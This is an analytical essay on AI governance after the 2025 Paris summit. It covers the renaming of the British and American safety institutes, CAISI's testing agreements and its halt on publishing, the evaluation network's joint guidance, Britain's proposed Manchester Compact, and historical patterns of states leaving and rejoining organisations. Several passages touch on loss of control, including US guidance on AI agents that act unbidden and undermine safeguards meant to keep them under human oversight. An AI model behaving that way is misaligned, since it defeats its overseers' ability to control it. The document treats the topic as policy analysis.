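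The argument that summits are the wrong thing to measure is too convenient if people adopt it only after a summit disappoints them. A week before Paris, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) listed the Bletchley Declaration among the series' early achievements. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the earlier summits as perhaps the most promising step towards international coordination on safety. Anyone who gained confidence in coordination from Bletchley should have lost some after Paris, because otherwise no evidence could count against the hope of coordination.

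Mowshowitz also thought the Paris summit did harm by coordinating governments against safety. If he is right, summits can change what governments do, and their failures matter beyond their value as evidence. It was also not obvious in 2024, when ministers still hoped for risk thresholds, that the summits could produce nothing of substance.

Those who argue that summit declarations are the wrong measure can meet these objections by giving all declarations equally little weight. Washington's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration would then count for as little as its refusal to sign in Paris, and so would a strong declaration from the next host. They must also say in advance which events would count as evidence about coordination. Otherwise they could dismiss any later failure as the wrong thing to measure, including failed talks between two governments or a halt in the sharing of results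 among safety institutes.

### What each reading predicts

The predictions below are inferences from the arguments, since neither group of writers has published a list of tests.

| Reading | Expected | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Political cycle | A new American administration accepts commitments that Trump's refused, including some that cost its companies something | A president from the other party takes office and keeps refusing them |
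| Political cycle | Severe risks return to summit agendas when a host without a large investment campaign takes over | Successive hosts with different interests all leave them out |
| Political cycle | Public concern about AI begins to cost politicians votes, and they move towards agreements | Concern stays high through several elections and policy doesn't respond |
| Wrong measure | Signing a summit text has little connection with a government's later conduct on dangerous models | Signatories adopt clearly stronger safeguards than similar countries that refused |
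| Wrong measure | Practical cooperation among technical bodies continues when summit politics turn sour | Testing and exchanges collapse along with the declarations |
| Wrong measure | Any first limits on frontier AI come from a small group of states and firms | A large summit or UN conference produces the first enforceable limits |

Someone can believe that summits are the wrong place to look for evidence and still be as pessimistic as any skeptic, because that belief involves no prediction about whether limits will ever come. The political-cycle reading is easier to prove wrong because it involves a prediction that something will change. Its main test in the United States cannot come before January 2029, when the next presidential term begins, but Britain and other countries can provide earlier tests. Evidence on technical cooperation is already available, because both governments that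 refused to sign in Paris kept their institutes under new names.

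## Whether practical cooperation survived the renaming of the safety institutes

Within four months of the Paris summit, both governments that had refused to sign its statement removed "safety" from their institutes' names. A name is easy to change, so the renaming may mean little. If the retreat also affected the institutes' work, there should be changes in which models they tested, what they published, and whether they still shared methods with other countries.

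### The British announcement

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the summit closed. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) wrote that the name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

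The UK government announced the renaming in a press release titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which ties the change to Labour's economic programme. It also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic. That agreement was about using AI to help the economy grow, so it isn't evidence about testing.

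The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to an official statement in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. JD Vance had complained about ideological bias and censorship in Paris that same week, so Britain was dropping the topics most likely to irritate Washington, whether or not that was the motive. It may not have dropped much work, since the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that its focus had been on security "from the start".

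Loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, stayed in the remit. Kyle's statement to Parliament on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), covered more than the hostile people that "security" usually suggests. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might also come "from the models themselves", and he said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. It would test models from any country, open or closed, and share its research with allies. A minister repeated the statement in the House of Lords the same day. The Lords version, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), begins with the government's plans for AI-led growth and presents managing risk as a condition of that growth.

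Critics doubted that so little had changed. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told UKAuthority that the government, which had refused to sign in Paris, now appeared to be pivoting from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, took the renamed institute's planned work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, 2025). Such systems have security flaws of their own, so an institute that helps the armed forces adopt them could add to the dangers it is supposed to study.

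### The American announcement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed on 3 June with a plan to turn the US AI Safety Institute into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

Lutnick broke with the past much more openly than Kyle had. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge fit the institute poorly, since it had no power to regulate and tested models only when their developers agreed.

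The new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for malign foreign influence in AI systems built by America's adversaries. The list of dangers is close to the British one, but the word "demonstrable" seems to exclude harms that nobody had yet observed, which in June 2025 included most loss-of-control scenarios. Unlike Kyle, Lutnick made no exception for risks from the models themselves.

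CAISI's place in government barely changed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told its advisory committee that the centre would stay within NIST and act as industry's main point of contact for testing (NIST, 2025).

Observers disagreed about how much the name mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more hopeful. It saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and credited support from both parties for this, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

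### From more testing to less publishing

For almost a year, events suggested that practical cooperation had survived the renaming. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated 5 May 2026, announced that the centre would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. The original institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The new agreements raised the number of leading American developers cooperating with the centre from two to five.

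The testing was fairly thorough. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. Publicly released models refuse many dangerous requests, so testing them mostly measures the refusals. Testing without safeguards lets evaluators see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

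The centre's position weakened four weeks later, on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced models. The order, described in National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), ruled out compulsory licences and set up a voluntary framework. Officials were to design classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

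Within about a week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told the centre to take down its May announcement. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI. The order annoyed some people in the administration, who thought it gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role. CAISI kept testing models internally.

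CAISI also kept losing directors. In April the White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher days after he took charge, which some officials blamed on the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped. By autumn the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered officials to use his preferred term for AI.

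*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reported that on 8 November the centre still had no permanent head and wasn't publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

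### What the figures show

The table compares each institute before and after its first change of name. "Gap" marks missing information.

| Measure | UK AISI before February 2025 | UK AISI since | US institute before June 2025 | US institute since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £100 million set aside in 2023 for the taskforce it grew out of | About $80 million a year (implied by an AP comparison), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Gap | $10 million a year |
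| Staff | Gap | Gap | Gap | Number: gap; departures, and no permanent head since July 2026 |
| Models tested before release | Total: gap | Testing continues; total: gap | Total: gap | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some after release; no split by period |
| Published evaluations | Number: gap | Number: gap | Number: gap | Public assessments halted in June 2026 |
| Testing agreements with companies | Voluntary access; number: gap | Gap | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added |
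| Joint tests with other countries | With the United States, and one network exercise | Gap | With Britain, and one network exercise | Gap |
| International AI Safety Report | Agreed to it at Bletchley | Kyle cited the 2025 edition; backing for the 2026 edition: gap | Agreed to it at Bletchley | Backing for the 2026 edition: gap |

The clearest difference between the two countries is in funding. ABC News put the American centre's allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. Britain spends more on testing despite having a far smaller AI industry. The £100 million from 2023 wasn't an annual figure, so it can't be used to tell whether British spending rose when the institute was renamed.

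British spending is rising. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI in late October 2026. The press reports don't give a period for this sum, but it is larger than the institute's implied annual budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put protection from threats in the same package as help for British AI firms, much as Kyle had done in 2025. The institute has also moved up in government. The technology department handled its renaming, but by mid-2026 it was part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

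NIST's figure of 40 American evaluations is a running total that doesn't show how many came after June 2025, so the pace may have risen or fallen. The number of company agreements is firmer evidence, because the names and dates are public. That number rose under an administration whose vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". It is less clear what became of the May agreements after officials told CAISI to take down the announcement.

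The most important gap for international coordination is in joint tests. The American and British institutes' joint tests date from late 2024, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark that the two were still working together came too early to settle what happened in 2026. Both institutes test the same company's models, but they could do this without sharing the results.

### Research on loss of control

Indirect evidence suggests that Britain's institute has continued to work on the risk of models slipping out of human control, and has not narrowed its focus to criminals and foreign enemies since "security" replaced "safety" in its name. It still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and does not limit those risks to misuse. In 2026 it published an engineering playbook for people who build evaluations. It has also discussed with foreign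 colleagues how hard it is to test AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Loss of control is most likely to appear first in agents, since a system that only answers questions has few ways to act against its operators. But the difficulty of measuring agents also matters to a bank that wants to know whether one is reliable. So the institute's interest in agents shows only that its research could still address loss of control. A published test of whether a particular model evades supervision would be much stronger evidence that it did.

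The British government's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Because the unit is new, its funding is better evidence of ministers' priorities than of what UK AISI has been doing since 2025.

More surprisingly, the American centre issued guidance with the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in October 2026, four months after it stopped publishing assessments. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance concerns agents that act without instruction and undermine the rules or safeguards meant to keep them under human oversight. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under the guidance, developers should watch for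 unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before letting it resume work, and notify the government.

The centre was founded to study "demonstrable risks" but had come to address loss of control, presumably because agents had by then demonstrated it. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios had dismissed "so-called existential risk". The guidance covers accidents during training and testing that fall well short of human extinction, and it is voluntary. Even so, it draws on the centre's experience of testing frontier models, so the technical staff had evidently kept working on the problem.

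### The network under British coordination

The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described it in their 2024 mission statement as a new phase of cooperation "on AI safety". After talks in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex noted the missing word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

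Members described the change as a return to long-term priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also cited the pace of AI development and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. Britain took charge of the main technical forum from Bletchley and Seoul ten months after refusing to sign in Paris, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had lost interest in multilateral work.

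The network has kept meeting. Before the New Delhi summit, members set out points of agreement and open questions in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they then met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference and discussed their first joint guidance on good practice.

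The guidance addresses a real obstacle to cooperation. Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same hundred hacking problems, but one allows a few minutes and a single attempt at each, while the other allows an hour and several attempts. The second may well report a far more dangerous model, though neither has made a mistake. The members therefore agreed on advice about choosing tests, settings and scoring rules so that results are comparable. They also covered capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Any future limit on what models may do would need tests of this sort that all parties accepted.

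Three members published essays on questions the guidance left open. Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI product, not just the model inside it. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to first identify which decision their results would inform. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but wanted evaluators to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. How much to disclose is the hardest of these questions for the network, because governments are often least willing to share the results that matter most for safety.

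The network's emphasis has changed since 2024, however. The guidance is mainly for independent evaluators, and the British institute justified it largely by the need for "trusted adoption" of AI. Better measurement helps both companies choosing products and governments worried about biological weapons, but the network now promotes the first use more than the second.

The evidence that the United States still takes part is incomplete. The British institute still listed it among the ten members in 2026, and the new guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. The network also changed its name at a meeting in California. This does not prove that American officials came to Seoul or are working on the next round of guidance. The United States wrote none of the three essays, but six other members didn't write any either. The safest conclusion is that the United States has not left and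 that its methods still shape the network's work, even if its officials contribute less.

Continued US membership in the network is informative because the administration voted against the UN's scientific panel, and the network has no more power to make rules than the panel does. Unlike the panel, the network is made up of technical agencies, nearly all from allied or friendly countries, and does not include China.

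### Did "security" narrow the work or protect it?

In Britain, the renaming came with some losses, but they look small. The institute no longer covers bias or free speech, which matters to people whom a biased system might deny a job or a loan, but neither issue was what frightened the governments at Bletchley. The institute still works on the most severe risks, including those from the models themselves, and it now has more money and is closer to the prime minister within government.

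The new name alone doesn't explain the extra money in the October budget. Before the budget, AI agents had broken into real websites, and governments and companies had taken sites offline because of flaws that AI models found in the programming language PHP. After that, ministers might have given the institute more money whatever its name. Still, a body already dedicated to security probably found it easier to make its case to the Treasury.

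In the United States, renaming the safety institute protected it at first. Mark MacCarthy had hoped after the Paris summit that the institutes would survive under whatever name, and in June 2025 the American one did. It could easily have closed, since it had no statute of its own, was founded under Joe Biden, and had "safety", a word Vance disliked, in its name. Instead, it signed up more companies than before.

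In 2026, the White House began to take the security risks of AI seriously. Once model testing was a matter of national security, Cairncross and the NSA had a much stronger claim to control it than CAISI, a small civilian office inside a standards agency. The security label that had helped save the work in 2025 made it easier to take the work out of public view a year later. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers would also show readers how to do it. But security didn't require complete secrecy, since CAISI had published assessments before June.

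Secrecy also limits what can be shared abroad. Washington may pass classified results to its closest intelligence partners, especially Britain, but it is much less likely to show them to Kenya or Singapore, which also belong to the network. Nobody outside government can check evaluations that are kept secret. American testing could therefore continue undiminished under the new order while adding almost nothing to a common understanding among states.

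The surviving cooperation reaches the second of the four grades, shared science and testing, but consists mostly of shared science. Members agree on methods and publish advice together, but there is no evidence of joint tests since the institutes changed their names. Under the October guidance, American developers should warn their own government about runaway agents. Warning another government would reach the third grade, incident communication, but neither the institutes nor the network has arranged for that.

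This fits two of the readings about equally well. Skeptics who blame lasting rivalry expected testing to continue where it served national security, mostly among allies. Those who consider summits the wrong thing to measure expected technical work to outlast a bad summit. Both expectations have held, though the timing slightly favours the second group. In the four months after Washington endorsed the New Delhi declaration, CAISI took on three more companies and then had to stop publishing its assessments, neither of which could have been predicted from the endorsement.

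## Whether policy changes when governments change

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and that November Britain proposed a global compact on AI safety. The next American presidential term doesn't begin until January 2029, so Britain is the closest test so far of the political-cycle reading. The test is imperfect because the Labour Party governed throughout and AI had become much more alarming by the time Burnham acted.

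### Britain before Burnham

Labour came to power in 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In December 2025, a Labour supporter of a ban on superintelligence complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government had still not introduced a bill, and blamed competing priorities.

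Ministers had also adopted a cheerful tone. Kyle renamed the safety institute in a February 2025 speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and said Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists". But he also said the institute's scientists wanted to understand, among other things, how AI could undermine human control.

Pressure on Starmer grew over the following months. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that in December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties called for stricter AI regulation, in a campaign that urged him to resist American influence. The technology department replied that existing rules already covered AI.

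Starmer's government did take small steps internationally. David Lammy appealed to the UN Security Council in September 2025, and Britain became coordinator of the safety institutes' network that December. Both happened more than six months before Burnham took office, so the change of prime minister can't fully explain Britain's course.

### A pledge in New York and another missing signature

The American commerce secretary said that every G20 member endorsed the Carolina Principles, nonbinding guidelines that Washington proposed, on 2 September 2026. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the guidelines call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Britain is a G20 member, so Burnham's government began the autumn supporting the American position.

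A week later Burnham faced questions in the House of Commons. The Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from UK AISI. That same day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that Burnham agreed AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safer. He had by then given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, wrote to Burnham and the UN secretary-general to ask for a treaty on superintelligence.

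Burnham went further in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* quotes his promise to put AI "at the heart of the UK's G20 presidency next year". He also promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". He said Britain would act as an honest broker because it was close to America, had deep ties with Europe, and also worked with China, India and Brazil. President Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that he rejected any global control of AI.

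Burnham chose as his precedent the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups and agreed on principles that each country then put into practice itself (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). This model suits a government that wants to avoid a fight with Washington, since it requires neither a treaty nor a world regulator. But the G20 also created the Financial Stability Board in response to that crisis, and the Carolina Principles discourage new bodies like it for AI. In the same speech, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on using AI to protect critical infrastructure.

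Burnham also declined to join an existing initiative. That week Norway and Finland presented a declaration on keeping frontier AI under human control, with a proposal for a global oversight system. Twenty-two countries supported it, including Germany, Canada, Ireland and Australia, but the United States and Britain did not. Jones called the signatories Britain's "natural allies", in LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham answered that his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

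Britain's motive is somewhat clearer here than it was in Paris. An article on the Armenian site mitk.am (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking, who said that Burnham wanted more international cooperation but feared that signing formal accords at this stage would alienate the White House. Washington also had leverage, having told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. Jones acknowledged that Britain was staying close to Washington partly because of the institute's special access to American models.

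Judged only by signatures, Burnham's government behaved much as Starmer's had in Paris. It did not sign a text that Washington also rejected, and said it would pursue the subject elsewhere. Britain still depended on American companies after the change of leader, as the structural reading would predict. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the European Union would push Britain aside if they could.

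### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his plan in detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when its leaders meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four proposed guardrails. The right-hand column below gives the main question each one leaves open.

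| Guardrail | What Burnham proposes | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Whether a developer must stop work on a system that fails this test |
| Transparency | Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly | Whether reports go to foreign governments |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who appoints the experts, and whether other countries would trust them |
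| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | What this means for models that anyone can download |

The proposals are more specific than anything in the Paris statement, and they again cover the severe risks that its signatories left out. Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. That would intrude seriously on developers, but it would not by itself let states verify each other's compliance. If British experts inspected Google DeepMind and Chinese experts inspected DeepSeek, the United States would not know from either inspection whether China was keeping its word. An agreement between rivals would need experts whom both sides accepted, and Burnham has not said how to find them.

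His main evidence was a letter from UK AISI dated 29 November, which he had asked the institute to publish. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this speeds up development. It said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could one day build better AI without human involvement. It believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes another passage, in which the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

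The most alarming phrase in the coverage was probably Burnham's own. Reuters attributed to the letter the claim that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". But in the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham says this after he finishes quoting the letter. The institute's scientists had expressed a belief and stressed their doubts about it. This official advice is still remarkable, because no British government body had previously told a prime minister in public that control might fall behind.

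Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the summit, where the American hosts also want leaders to adopt the Carolina Principles. Britain could sign those principles without ruling out the compact, because existing national institutes could do the checking, but signing would make it harder to propose a new international inspectorate.

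By 4 December, Politico was describing the plan as a diplomatic minefield. As the Greek news site Enikos summarised the article, Burnham has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, while internal disagreements and a tight timetable make consensus very hard to reach. The headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". The 22 countries behind the Norwegian and Finnish declaration already form such a coalition. A British version would add little without the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the most capable models.

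The companies may not cooperate either. Byrne told the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would accept the principles. Burnham answered that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. An agreement built on transparency would have to settle who decides what a developer may redact.

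### Agreement abroad before law at home

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. The statement from Downing Street is consistent with this report. It mentions one bill, on cybersecurity, which extends security duties to data centres and managed IT providers. The bill also requires essential services such as health and energy to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Under the plans so far, a hospital would be legally required to report a serious attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would have no such duty, only a request from the prime minister to be transparent.

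This order is defensible. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law would apply to them mainly when they sold their models in Britain, and they could respond by releasing models there later. If many countries adopted the same standards, a company would gain little by avoiding any one of them. Burnham can also tell suspicious governments that he hasn't already decided what the rules should be.

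But waiting for a global deal before passing a British bill lets reluctant governments delay British law, and the US government is the most reluctant. The European Union legislated without waiting for other governments. The Manchester summit is a year away, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act. Officials had earlier threatened developers with legislation if they didn't give Britain full visibility of new models, but that threat loses force once companies know that a bill must wait for a global deal.

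The structural reading would be weakened if a new government accepted burdensome limits that its predecessor had refused. Britain's has not yet done so. Burnham has changed what Britain proposes, and the October budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services. But he has not yet imposed binding limits on a British developer, signed an agreement that Starmer refused, or accepted foreign inspectors.

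### What caused the turn

Burnham's own explanation is that the facts changed. He told the committee that while preparing for the G20, he had begun to hear comments from various people that pointed towards a change in Britain's posture. He cited the institute's letter, conversations with the heads of laboratories, and a rise in attacks. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had gained prominence since July.

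The timing partly supports him. His language became far more urgent between September and the end of November, and he was prime minister the whole time, so a change of leader can't explain that part of the shift. In the last week of November, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature showed the attackers had used AI tools. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

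IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that investigators had not established who was behind the attack, and that Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports of AI-assisted attacks. Organisations may also be reporting more of these attacks because they have started looking for them. The attack on the department can help to explain the tone of 30 November, but not the pledge at the UN, which was made two months before the attack.

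Events alone don't explain the turn either. Trump's administration was watching the same technology and faced many of the same incidents, and the agents that had broken into websites belonged to American companies. Yet he kept rejecting international guardrails, a contrast drawn in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A government's response must therefore also depend on either its leader or the country.

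A skeptic would attribute Britain's turn to the country's position rather than to its leader. The United States leads in AI and would have to give something up under a shared limit. Britain would lose much less from restraint, because its best-known frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The race argument concerns states that stand to lose a lead, and a country without one could call for restraint under almost any leader. Britain's turn is therefore weak evidence against the structural reading, even if Burnham is sincere.

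Other causes are possible. Britain was due to hold the G20 presidency in 2027 whoever was prime minister, which gave a new leader looking for a role in the world an obvious opportunity. Byrne says a report to the Commons two weeks before the hearing had set out many of the same principles. Ministers may also have learned from the American hold on model access how little they could rely on a private arrangement with Washington. All of these changed within a few months of one another, and one country's experience isn't enough to separate their effects.

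Britain was able to change policy quickly because it had kept the institute, which Burnham thanked Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, for founding. The institute had survived a change of party in 2024, a new name in 2025 and a change of prime minister in 2026, so its scientists were in place to warn Burnham when capabilities advanced. If Starmer's government had closed it after Paris, Burnham would have depended on the companies for information.

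### How often states come back

The historical record contains far more cases of states leaving international arrangements and returning to them. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) summarise a dataset that covers 198 countries and 534 organisations since 1914. It includes only organisations that rest on a treaty, have at least three member states and a secretariat, and meet regularly. Because organisations don't report changes of membership to any central register, the researchers found most of the exits by searching a large archive of news reports, and they also used the organisations' own archives. They then combined statistical tests with case studies and interviews.

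Good Authority's *good to know exiting an international organization* reports 488 exits from international organisations. Of these, 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and the rest were suspensions. The withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 organisations, and in an average year about one country in fifty left an organisation. The rate has not risen over the past 10 to 15 years. By some calculations, states do not follow through on about 90 per cent of their threats to leave.

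About half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organisation. The researchers write "over half" in their summary and "about half" elsewhere. States returned when the organisation had reformed, when domestic politics had changed, or when they realised they had overestimated their leverage.

| Country and organisation | Left | Returned | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, International Whaling Commission | 1959 | 1962 | 3 |
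| Netherlands, International Whaling Commission | 1970 | 1977 | 7 |
| United States, UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| Iceland, International Whaling Commission | 1992 | 2002 | 10 |
| United States, UNESCO | 2018 | 2023 | 5 |

These five are examples, not a random sample, so their average means little. They do show that "temporary" can describe absences of very different lengths. This matters for optimists who cite the return rate, because a country that comes back after twenty years counts the same as one that comes back after three.

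UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is the most useful example. Ronald Reagan took the United States out, and another Republican, George W. Bush, took it back in, partly because UNESCO had reformed and partly because he wanted international support over Iraq. So a return doesn't require a change of party, though this one came only under the third president after Reagan. Joe Biden's administration rejoined in 2023 because it didn't want China to shape global standards in its absence, a motive that bears directly on AI. Rivalry with China, an obstacle to cooperation in the structural reading, can also lead a government to rejoin an institution. But the United States is due to leave UNESCO for a third time on 31 December 2026.

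Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between populist or nationalist governments and withdrawal from international organizations. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had drifted from other members' or when their power was declining. The first condition fits the United States on AI well, but the second doesn't, because the country leads the field. Their findings are a reason not to blame the retreat entirely on Trump's brand of politics, though they acknowledge that a general pattern can't settle an individual case.

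The return rate also applies only loosely to the AI summits. They have no treaty, membership or permanent secretariat, so a refusal to sign in Paris wouldn't count as a withdrawal in the dataset, and there is nothing formal to rejoin. This makes returning easier, since a new president only has to send a delegation and sign the next text. It also makes returning less significant, because rejoining a forum isn't the same as accepting limits on frontier AI, which the skeptics' forecast was about.

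When a powerful state leaves, others sometimes follow. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, where only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the scientific panel. The remaining states may even find it easier to agree. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suspect that governments could not have concluded the recent pandemic treaty if the United States had still been in the negotiations. A health treaty can do some good without the United States, but a frontier AI treaty would do much less because it would leave out most of the world's frontier developers.

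### The Paris climate agreement

The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice within ten years. Barack Obama accepted it in September 2016 without asking the Senate, treating it as within his own authority. Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that he would withdraw. But the agreement barred parties from giving notice in their first three years and delayed withdrawal for a year after notice, so the United States remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after that year's presidential election. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

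Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The three-year bar no longer applied, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

US reversals on the Paris Agreement fit the political-cycle explanation better than any other case, since each followed a change of president and Biden's took less than a month. Because of the agreement's waiting periods, Trump's first withdrawal took effect more than three years after he announced it, and the US was out for less than four months before it rejoined. Governments writing an AI agreement could include similar waiting periods, though a country that has stopped cooperating may contribute little while it remains a legal member.

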